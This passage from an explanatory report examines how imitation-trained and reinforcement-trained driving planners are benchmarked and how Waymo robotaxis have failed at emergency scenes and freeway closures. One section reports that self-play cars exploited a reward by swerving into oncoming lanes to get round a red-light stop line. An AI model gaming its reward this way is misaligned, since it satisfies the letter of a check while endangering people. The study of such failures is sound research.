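The researchers then checked whether this version reacted to the right things. They ran 20 scenes with and without a stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles, leaving everything else the same. The software behaved correctly every time. This is much better evidence against causal confusion than low error on recorded driving, though it covers only two causes, both ordinary.

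The test used 20 variations of a scene that engineers set up themselves, so it cannot give a failure rate for real roads. The 10 per cent collision figure is also hard to interpret on its own, because some of the starts may have left too little room for any driver. The planner later drove a real car, and Waymo published videos of the drives, but Bansal and colleagues themselves judged the planner not yet fully competitive with conventional ones.

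### Good scores and bad driving

The Waymo team also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples. Plain copying came closer to the human's path than the final version did, so the test favored the planner that could not get back into its lane.

Dauner and colleagues measured this gap for a set of planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. They tested on 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each. The open-loop score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely a planned path matches the human's over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers progress, safety margins, speed limits and comfort, and usually drops to zero if the car causes a collision. The researchers ran the closed-loop test twice, once with other vehicles repeating their recorded movements and once with simulated vehicles that could react.

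| Planner | Approach | Match with human path | Driving, recorded traffic | Driving, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The planner that most closely matched recorded human driving was among the worst at controlling the car. PlanCNN drove best of the learned planners but matched the recordings less well. Both results may be because it does not receive the car's own motion as an input.

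IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a formula from 2000 for following the car in front. It keeps to the middle of a lane and sets the car's acceleration to

$$a\,(1-P-Q)$$

Here $P=(v/v_0)^{\delta}$ compares the car's speed $v$ with its target speed $v_0$, and $Q=(s^*/s)^2$ compares its desired gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$, with the actual gap $s$. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. On a clear road at low speed, $P$ and $Q$ are both small and the car accelerates at nearly $a$. As the car nears its target speed, $P$ approaches 1 and its acceleration decreases. If the gap shrinks below $s^*$, $Q$ exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

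In one example, the simple rule, IDM, scores badly on the first test because it picks a different lane from the human, which puts its path metres away from the recording. It does better on the second test because it stays safely on the road. PDM-Open picks the human's lane and scores well on the first test, but when it has to drive, its small errors feed into its next plan and the car soon leaves the road.

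Dauner and colleagues also showed that the open-loop score could change while the driving stayed the same. The simulated car steers by only the first two seconds of a planned path. PDM-Closed had an open-loop score of 42. When they added a small network that adjusted only the part of the path beyond two seconds, the score doubled to 84 and the car drove exactly as before. When they let the network adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose another three points, but the driving score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

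The result does not establish that rules are better than learning. The planners received perfect object positions, which no real car has, and a detailed map, which a real car may lack. The reactive traffic also ran on a version of IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that this may favour a planner built on the same assumptions. That can't fully explain IDM's lead over PlanCNN, because IDM also scored higher in recorded traffic, though only by 76 to 73. The researchers also did not specifically test new towns or unfamiliar kinds of scene. IDM would presumably stop behind a fire engine blocking its lane and wait for it to leave.

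### Planning with blank camera images

Some planners score well on recordings while making little use of what their cameras show. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) investigated this with nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving recordings. They trained a small network without camera input to predict the car's path for the next three seconds from its speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command.

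The path planned by the network without cameras was on average 0.35 metres from the human's. UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners that use cameras, were off by 0.46 and 0.37 metres when they also received data on the car's own motion. All three had collision rates between 0.33 and 0.37 per cent. Without the motion data, UniAD and VAD did much worse than the network without cameras. Even a rule that carried straight on at the current speed was off by only 0.83 metres, because 73.9 per cent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead.

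The researchers then replaced the trained VAD planner's camera images with blanks. Its object detection score fell to zero, as expected, but its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and halved the speed reading instead, the error rose to 3.19 metres. The planned path depended far more on the speed reading than on the camera images.

The cameras still helped VAD avoid collisions. With blank images, its collision rate rose by more than half, from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent. Most stretches had little to hit, so this barely affected the average.

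The ranking also changed when Li and colleagues counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. The network without cameras did so in 2.93 per cent of cases and UniAD in 1.59 per cent. They also found that UniAD's final step, which moves the path away from occupied ground, cut collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. The step had looked like an improvement because the usual scores did not count road-edge crossings.

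All of these tests were open-loop, so none of them measured how far VAD would have driven with its cameras blanked out. The researchers doubt that withholding the car's speed would fix the problem, because nuScenes contains mostly easy driving.

### Rare scenes in newer tests

Waymo's WOD-E2E, the 2025 collection of rare scenes, addresses two of these weaknesses, because its scenes are difficult and its scores are based on experts' ratings instead of the path the human driver took.

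*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses a single front camera. Because of findings like those of Li and colleagues, the researchers feed the car's past motion into the network at only one point, where the network has to combine it with the image. On the dataset's private test, the planner averaged 7.765 out of 10, compared with 7.688 for GTRS-Dense and 7.645 for DrivoR, two competing planners.

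The three planners are within only 0.12 points of each other. They also rank in the same order by average distance from the recorded path, which was 1.40, 1.48 and 1.49 metres on a separate set of scenes. Three planners are too few to tell how often the experts' ratings would change a ranking.

A planner can also average near 7.8 and still fail seriously in some scenes. It would average 7.75, for example, if it earned a 9 in three-quarters of the scenes and a 4 in the rest. Gagvani and colleagues report that their planner, which had the best average, led in six of the dataset's 11 scene categories. Because WOD-E2E is an open-loop test, a car that would stop for a fire engine and never restart could still get a high rating for the path on which it stops.

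Few tests of learned planners so far include ambulances, fire engines or an officer's hand signals. The obstacles in Waymo's 2018 experiments were a parked car and a slow one, and NoCrash has only ordinary cars and pedestrians. WOD-E2E includes roadworks, where cones are common, but its overall scores combine coned-off lanes with other difficulties. *PlanT 2.0* can treat emergency vehicles as a separate class, but it receives their exact positions from the simulator. None of these tests measures how well a planner trained to copy human drivers handles a street that firefighters have just closed.

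In *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues tested how flashing emergency lights affect a car's perception. They showed several common object detectors camera footage of vehicles with their emergency lights on. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and the software ignores objects that score below a threshold. As the lights flashed, the vehicle's score rose and fell, sometimes dropping below the threshold, so the detector could stop detecting a vehicle that was in plain view.

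This experiment tested only detectors, not planners trained to copy human drivers. A planner that works from a list of detected objects would perform worse whether engineers had written its rules by hand or trained it on human driving, because the emergency vehicle would keep disappearing from the list. Researchers would need to test separately how the lights affect the path planned by an end-to-end policy, which has no separate detector.

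## Whether more data or trial-and-error training closes the gap

Developers have two main remedies for the failures that turn up in simulators. They can record far more human driving and search it for unusual events, or they can train the model by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it for driving safely. More data has improved driving models on average, and trial-and-error training has reduced crashes in difficult traffic. None of the main studies reports separate results for streets closed by fire crews, so the effect of either remedy there can only be inferred.

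### The case for scale

Supporters of scale argue that a large enough collection of recorded driving contains many examples of situations that a single driver rarely meets. One driver may come across a street full of fire engines once in several years, but a company with hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings can use software to find every such scene and train on all of them. They therefore consider the 100 hours that Codevilla and colleagues gathered in one small simulated town too little to judge imitation by.

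The best evidence for this argument comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, drew on 447,000 hours of people driving the company's cars, including road closures and encounters with emergency vehicles. They trained 84 models, which received lists of nearby road users, lanes and traffic lights and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The team varied the size of the model, the number of examples and the compute $C$, the total number of calculations in training. With the best mix of size and examples for each budget, the loss followed

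$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$$

The first term is a power law with a negative exponent $b$, so it shrinks by the same fraction each time the compute $C$ doubles. The constant $L_\infty$ is a floor that extra compute does not lower. Some of it may be unavoidable, because no model can predict with certainty whether the driver ahead is about to turn. The team suspects that too little data, overlapping examples and sparse inputs from the perception software also raised it.

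The researchers then gave the models a route and had them make 30-second drives in a simulator. A drive failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. Failures fell as training compute rose. This seems to contradict Dauner and colleagues, who found that the planners closest to human paths drove worst. Baniodeh and colleagues reply that such comparisons mix planners of different designs, whereas theirs varies only scale. Their reply is fair, but they concede that their range of compute, a little over a hundredfold, is too narrow to establish a law for driving performance.

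At every step, their model generated 128 possible paths, and the simulated car followed the one closest on average to all the others, with a preference for paths that made progress. The car could therefore fail to use a rare response that the model had learned from its data. If five of the 128 paths turned back at a closed street and the rest drove on, for example, the car would almost certainly drive on.

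Other drivers' movements are useful training data too. In the Waymo study, ten miles of watching other road users were as useful for training as two to three miles of human driving in the recording car. At a blocked junction, a model could therefore learn from everyone who turns round in front of the car, as well as from the car's own driver.

Choosing the right recordings can matter more than having more of them. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, an earlier Waymo study, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to pick out ten-second recordings in which a planner would probably crash or nearly crash. They then tested behaviour cloning on the hardest 1 per cent of scenes and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. A model trained on 6.4 million unselected recordings failed in 9.7 per cent of these scenes, while one trained on 400,000 recordings from the hardest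 tenth failed in 5.8 per cent. Training on only the 40,000 hardest recordings raised the failure rate to 7.7 per cent, presumably because the model had too little driving to learn from.

### What halving the error would take

A study at Nvidia supplies numbers for a worked example. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an end-to-end model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured how far the end of its three-second path lay from the human's, and scaled the errors so that the largest was 1. With $x$ hours of data, the error $e$ was close to

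$$e(x)=0.543+1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

Only the second term shrinks with more data. To halve it, $x$ must grow by a factor of $2^{1/0.396}$, or about 5.8. This factor rises very quickly as the exponent gets smaller. The table starts from 8,192 hours of driving and assumes, purely for illustration, one emergency scene per 100 hours, or about 82 scenes at the start.

| Exponent | Data needed to halve the shrinking part | Total hours | Emergency scenes added |
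|---|---|---|---|
| 0.396 (fitted) | 5.8 times | 47,000 | 390 |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 262,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 8.4 million | 84,000 |

In the first row, the team records 39,000 more hours to get 390 more emergency scenes. At 30 seconds each, those scenes would fill a little over three hours of footage. Mining makes them easy to train on, but someone still has to drive past them, so a company such as Tesla, which can draw on recordings from customers' cars, has an advantage. The 390 scenes also have to cover very different events, from an officer waving traffic through a red light to a hose across one lane.

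In the curve that Naumann and colleagues fitted to their results, the error at 8,192 hours of data is about 0.58. Of that, 0.543 would remain however much data they collected, so even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7 per cent. They estimate that a 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5 per cent improvement 273,000. Those estimates may be too low, because when the team fitted the curve to the smaller datasets, it predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours to reach an accuracy that in fact took 8,192.

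The floor depends on the model, however. With a larger image network, the researchers reached the same accuracy from about 3,000 hours. Lane changes, which made up 3 per cent of the data, improved more slowly with extra data than lane keeping did. Emergency manoeuvres might improve more slowly still, but nobody has measured this.

When the Nvidia models drove in a simulator, the gains stopped much earlier. On two quiet stretches of highway, the distance the car covered before leaving the road increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about a kilometre. Neither altered training images nor a larger planning network helped. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also reports that path errors on recordings kept falling while closed-loop driving did not keep improving. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, raising the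 share of rare scenes did produce large gains in that study.

These results are hard to reconcile with Waymo's, but the experiments differ in several ways. Waymo's models received clean lists of objects and had over fifty times as much data, while Nvidia's had to interpret simulated camera images after training on real ones. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports Waymo's results, since its cloned models drove better in a simulator as the number of training scenes grew. It also reports results by type of case. Reversing was so rare that its scores varied widely between runs. No reversing collisions occurred once the training set passed 5,000 scenes, but there were too few cases to establish much.

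### Practising with a reward

More recordings do not change what imitation asks of the model, which is to match a person. Reinforcement learning gives it a second aim. Starting from a copied model, a typical version works like this:

1. The simulator sets up a recorded scene and the model drives the car in it.
2. At every step, a formula gives the car a reward, or a penalty for something such as getting too close to another vehicle.
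3. A second network, called the critic, learns to predict the total reward that will follow from each action.
4. Training makes the actions that the critic rates highly more probable, while a separate term keeps the model close to human driving.

Lu and colleagues trained on both aims together, alternating between eight updates for the reward and one for imitation. Their model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\bigl[\log \pi(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

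The first part of the training objective is the expected reward while the model drives. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.92, so a penalty eight steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. The second part is standard behaviour cloning, weighted by $\lambda$. Both parts guide the model in ordinary traffic, but only the reward guides it in situations that the recordings do not cover.

The reward covered only the car's distance from other vehicles and from the road's edge, so the car had to learn everything else about good driving by imitation. If the nearest vehicle was $d$ metres away, the car received $\min(d-1,\,0)$, which is zero at any distance over a metre and $-0.6$ at 40 centimetres. A similar penalty applied within a metre of the road's edge and grew to $-2$ beyond it.

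The table compares four ways of training on the hardest tenth of the recordings. In closed-loop imitation, the model practises in the simulator but learns only to drive like a human.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
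| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination failed 38 per cent less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, it had no advantage over closed-loop imitation and drove less far. Some of its safety may therefore have come from driving more cautiously, although Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

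The simulator could also distort the results. Other road users repeated their recorded movements, and in 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined model, one of them hit the car after the car had departed from the recording. A real driver might have braked. Each test lasted only ten seconds, so a car that stopped in front of an ambulance and stayed there would have passed.

### Training without human paths to copy

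Newer systems no longer use the human's path as a target. *ZTRS* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that takes camera images and chooses among 16,384 fixed four-second paths. For each recorded scene, a program scores every path in advance. It multiplies the results of several pass-or-fail checks (for collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and running red lights) by an average of milder measures such as comfort and progress, so failing one check can reduce the whole score to zero.

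Ordinary trial and error tries one action and learns from what follows. ZTRS can use all the scores at once, because it has a complete list of paths. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of choosing path $a$ in scene $s$, and $\Psi(s,a)$ is that path's score after a correction for jerky changes of plan, training raises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\Psi(s,a)$$

The model does not drive during training, so it never has to deal with the results of an earlier mistake. It also still relies partly on human driving, because the developers got their list of paths by grouping those in the nuPlan recordings.

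ZTRS did about as well as planners trained on human paths. On Navhard, a test built from difficult real and synthetic scenes, it scored 45.5 out of 100, against 45.3 for the best version of GTRS-Dense, an imitation-based planner. The developers had halved the list of paths at test time, and with the full list ZTRS scored 43.4. It also had the benefit of training on nearly the same score that the test uses. Even so, the network did slightly better on ordinary scenes when Li and colleagues trained it on human paths instead, scoring 86.2 against 85.3.

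HUGSIM is a more independent test, in which the planner drives through 3D reconstructions of recorded streets with added vehicles. ZTRS averaged 28.9 and GTRS-Dense 28.6. In the "extreme" scenes, where other vehicles drive aggressively, ZTRS scored 11.0 and GTRS-Dense 14.3.

In self-play, copies of one model drive all the moving cars in a simulator and learn from meeting each other. In the best-known example, Gigaflow, the cars covered more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). As the cars improve, the traffic around them changes too, so near misses that people seldom record can occur repeatedly.

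Gigaflow's model needs a list of objects, which an end-to-end policy does not have. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) therefore first used self-play to train a small model with full knowledge of the simulated scene. They then had it correct a camera-based model as that model drove, as an expert does in DAgger. The camera images showed plain boxes and strips, so the team afterwards adapted the model's vision to real photographs. In this simulator, behaviour cloning stopped improving after about 100 million steps of experience, while the self-play version continued to improve.

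On HUGSIM, the researchers compared their planner with two imitation-trained versions of the same design, called DrivoR. One was also trained on simulated recoveries from bad positions.

| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Imitation with simulated recoveries | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| Self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

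Nearly all of the self-play planner's lead over the imitation planner came from the medium scenes, and it did much worse than the imitation planner in the extreme ones. Rowe and colleagues explain that the imitation planner drives fast and outruns cars trying to hit it, whereas theirs gives way and often gets stuck. The self-play planner's collisions were much gentler, averaging 1.95 metres a second against 5.27 for the imitation planner. That is a good trade-off in most traffic, but a stuck car is also a failure when it blocks a lane that an ambulance needs.

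A comparison with a simpler version of the planner suggests that practice of any kind accounted for most of the improvement. Behaviour cloning in the box world gave an average of 18.6. Letting a single car practise under the teacher's correction raised the average to 30.1, and having all the cars practise together added only 3.1 more.

### Rewards that someone has to write

A reward covers only the behaviour its designers thought of. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, and list every term in their reward. Cars earned 0.25 for reaching each point on their route and lost up to 1 for crossing a stop line at a red light. The stop line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so some cars swung into the oncoming lane and drove round it. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest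 came from a mismatch between their red-light rule and the test's.

The reward had no term for stop signs, partly because the map did not distinguish them from give-way signs. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 per cent happened where the car had nobody to give way to, and 14 per cent were dangerous. Their two models scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on one standard set of test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Both were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's model and had not trained on the test's maps, so the result does not discredit self-play.

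An officer directing traffic would cause the same problem, because a path that obeys the officer can fail the red-light or wrong-way check in the ZTRS score. Unless the scoring program has an exception for officers, training would teach the car to disobey them. The exception is easy to write, but the training scenes must then include officers and a record of what each one is signalling.

Lu and colleagues address the general problem by keeping imitation as part of the training, so engineers need to write only a few safety rules and the model learns the rest from the recordings. This helps in situations where people have shown the model what to do, but it helps less with an officer's signals, which are still rare in the recordings.

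A related worry is that cars that practise only with each other, known as self-play, may develop habits that human drivers cannot read. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and proposes rewarding cars for driving as an imitation-trained model would. Very little human data may be enough. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars that had practised on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9 per cent of tests. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut that to 16.8 per cent, while three hours cut it only to 21.8 per cent. Practising on 10,000 maps with no human data cut it to 3.2 per cent, so more varied practice reduced collisions far more than human data did.

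### Simulated crews and generated scenes

Self-play makes the behavior of cars more varied, but pedestrians mostly follow fixed paths. In the Tartu simulator these paths are computed beforehand, while Rowe and colleagues replay recorded pedestrian movements. The Tartu model also does not receive the type of each object, because the perception software on the team's real car does not supply it, so a parked fire engine would be represented as just another large box.

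Simulated road users could be made more responsive by training them on how people behave. Waymo's 2025 tests already included road users trained by imitation, which can react to the car. But they also learned from recordings. If those recordings contain few drivers making way for a siren, the simulated drivers will do it poorly, and a planner trained with them may learn to predict other drivers' behaviour incorrectly.

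Supporters of simulation reply that software can alter ordinary recordings to produce scenes that nobody filmed. Navhard turns 244 real starting scenes into 4,164 synthetic ones, and HUGSIM adds aggressive vehicles that never drove on the recorded streets. Generated data can also improve training. Adding simulated recoveries raised one planner's average score, but only because it did better on the medium scenes, and its scores fell at the other three levels. In these cases, the software generates a new position for the car or a new manoeuvre by an ordinary vehicle. Rowe and colleagues leave generating rare starting scenes to future work and acknowledge that their box world cannot represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting, so it would also lack flashing lights and a hose across the road.

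### What remains open about emergency scenes

Waymo's scaling study comes closest to testing this, because its recordings include emergency vehicles and its measure of failure would count a car that froze while the human drove on. But the published result is a single count across varied scenes, so a drop in total failures doesn't show whether failures at fire scenes also fell.

Researchers could test whether more data closes the gap by training the same model with ten, a hundred and a thousand emergency scenes, keeping the ordinary driving data fixed, and letting each version drive through emergency scenes it had not met before. If failures fell steeply with more scenes, the obvious remedy would be to search recorded driving for more emergencies. If failures fell only for the kinds of scene in the training set, so that examples of parked fire engines did not improve how the model handled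 hand signals, a company would need recordings of each kind.

It is still unclear whether the caution a car learns by trial and error in ordinary traffic carries over to emergencies. A car that has practised avoiding aggressive drivers would probably avoid hitting a fire engine, which is another large obstacle. But moving out of the engine's way is a different skill. The car may need to reverse or mount a kerb, and training discourages mounting kerbs if the reward penalises any approach to the road's edge.

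## Driverless taxis at emergency scenes

Driverless taxis have blocked ambulances, delayed fire crews and driven into closed roads in several American cities. Most of the recent recorded incidents involve Waymo, which runs far more of these cars than anyone else. Its cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers do. It is unclear whether copying human drivers is to blame for these incidents, because Waymo's software has many parts and the company has rarely told regulators which one failed.

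### From Cruise to the San Francisco power cut

Complaints first became common in San Francisco in 2023, when Waymo and Cruise were both running driverless taxis there. The fire department logged dozens of cases in which the cars got in its crews' way. That October, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a collision, but the software had not detected that she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

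Waymo had its worst day in the city on a Saturday in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers and put out traffic lights. GSMinfo's Russian-language article *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли* summarises the findings of Fast Company magazine, which reconstructed the day from city records. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many of them stopped and stayed put. A car in this position normally asks remote staff for help, but the staff had more requests than they could handle.

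Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. One Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a fire crew on its way to the substation spent several minutes freeing another. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, also had trouble getting through, but he eventually reached the company's co-chief executive and told her to halt the service, which she did.

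Waymos stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, according to figures disclosed at a later public hearing. People had to clear about 60 of the cars from the road by hand. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, so the software could in principle handle a dark light. The trouble arose when many cars sent requests for help at once.

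### A blocked ambulance and a federal letter

In March 2026 a man in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo standing in the road while an ambulance tried to reach a deadly shooting. The car inched forward without clearing the way. According to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, a police officer then appeared to talk to the company through the car's outside speaker, got in and drove it away. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room and that an officer had helped. The video and Waymo's account may both be right, since a car that starts a U-turn in front of an ambulance can end up sideways across its path.

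Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, said his crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the blockage affected any patient. He had still taken his concerns to Waymo. WIRED reported that first responders had also complained to federal officials about driverless cars.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator for vehicle safety. On 8 July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless cars. He described "a clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He rejected the idea that emergencies are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the design falls short even if no part has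 broken.

The letter contains no figures, so it is unclear how many incidents make up the pattern. It does not name Waymo either, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* identifies the company as the target. Axios also reports that NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation into the issue, though it often does so for similar concerns. Morrison asked for meetings by the end of the month. NHTSA's accompanying announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, mentions that the agency has begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

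### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In Phoenix the following spring, Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned work zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up during a ride that month despite construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

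Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled 3,871 cars in June. It owns all the cars and could send them new software, so the recall did not require taking them off the road. Waymo began the updates on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The problem returned in November. On the 5th, three Waymos entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 with a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake, which gives police room to clear debris or a crash further on. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the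 police. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get round them, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. The ban also covers testing, unless a specialist sits behind the wheel. Waymo then voluntarily suspended freeway rides in other states, but it still makes more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

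The company filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymos had entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Waymo had no permanent fix at the end of the month, so it was keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November.

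### What the incident counts measure

These incidents do not add up to a failure rate. Each count comes from a different body that was counting something different.

| Count | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,600 stoppages in San Francisco on one day in December 2025 | Stops of two minutes or longer | How many of them blocked anyone |
| 13 entries into freeway work zones, April and May 2026 | Events that Waymo reported for its recall | How many closures its cars handled correctly |
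| 11 closed-lane incidents, October and November 2026 | Events that Waymo reported for a later recall | The same, and whether Waymo counted in the same way |
| More than 100 reports by San Francisco bus drivers | Problems that drivers chose to record | Problems that nobody recorded |
| 536 Waymos in 572 crashes of autonomous vehicles, California, 2026 | Crashes, whoever caused them | Each company's mileage, and blocked roads |

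The last count, from Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet. Amazon's Zoox also runs robotaxis, but a company with few cars would appear in few crashes even if they drove badly.

The June update plainly did not end the freeway problem, since Waymo reported 13 entries over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. It may still have helped, because the company had more cars by autumn and had extended its freeway service to Austin in September. If its freeway mileage tripled, the rate per mile fell by more than two-thirds. If the mileage stayed the same, the rate fell by only about a fifth. The spring entries all happened on three days, which suggests that many cars got the same few closures wrong. Cars running the same software may well repeat one mistake at a confusing row of cones, where human drivers would respond in different ways.

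Video affects which incidents become known. The Austin ambulance and the traffic break both drew wide attention because someone filmed them, whereas people rarely post clips of a robotaxi pulling over properly for a fire engine. Publicity can also prompt an official inquiry. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymos passing stopped school buses after one media report of a single incident, and then looked for others. This selective attention makes the cars look worse than they are, but some failures also go unseen. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, by the campaigner Hatlestad (2026), reports that Waymo tells California how long its cars stop and where they stop away from the kerb, but has redacted this information from the public version as confidential.

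Few of the known incidents hurt anyone. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn freeway entries, and Luckritz believed that the Austin patients were not harmed. But injury counts are a poor measure of the harm from blocking an ambulance, because a delay may make a patient worse without anyone tracing that to the car.

### Why a safer car can still be a nuisance

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body funded by insurers, found that Waymos were in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, as Streetsblog USA reports. This figure deserves more trust than Waymo's own because the institute doesn't sell the cars. Waymo claims larger reductions of 82 per cent for crashes that cause injury and 95 per cent for serious ones, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

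The institute's comparison does not contradict the fire chiefs' complaints, because it counts only crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 police-reportable crashes over some distance, and Waymos have 32 over the same distance. If those Waymos also block 50 ambulances without touching them, the number of crashes is still 32. The comparison covers events such as the one in January 2026, when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, but not a car standing still in front of a fire station.

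The number of accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, even though the crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. A safety researcher would look at the rate, but a fire captain has to deal with every incident, and the number of incidents depends on fleet size as well as the rate.

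Waymo now provides roughly 500,000 trips a week. The share that end in trouble at an emergency scene is unknown, but if it were one in 10,000, a passenger who rides twice a week would expect such trouble about once in 96 years and could reasonably call the service reliable. Across the fleet, it would happen 50 times a week, or about 2,600 times a year. Missy Cummings of George Mason University says robotaxi delays last 20 minutes on average. If each case took that long to resolve, emergency crews and other drivers would face almost 17 hours of obstruction every week. A fleet five times as large would cause five times as much unless the software improved.

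Morrison insists that emergency scenes are not rare, while engineers who train driving models describe them as part of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each unusual but together common. Both can be right, because emergency scenes make up a tiny share of recorded miles but a large fleet encounters them every day.

Averages also don't show when failures happen together. The 1,600 stoppages during the power cut happened on one day, when the fire service and ambulances were busy with the same power cut. Spread evenly over a year, they would have come to four or five a day, which remote staff could presumably have managed. Hatlestad reports that Lurie fears stalled robotaxis could block streets that rescue crews need in a serious emergency. An earthquake would be a harder test than the power cut, and a low crash rate in normal weeks is little evidence of how the fleet would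 cope.

In deciding whether these cars should be on the road at all, a city would probably give the reduction in crashes more weight than the delays seen so far. The documented delays have mostly been short, and some of the avoided crashes would have injured people. But a city does not have to accept the delays to get fewer crashes, because the cars could be trained to get out of the way without crashing more often.

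### The software in a Waymo

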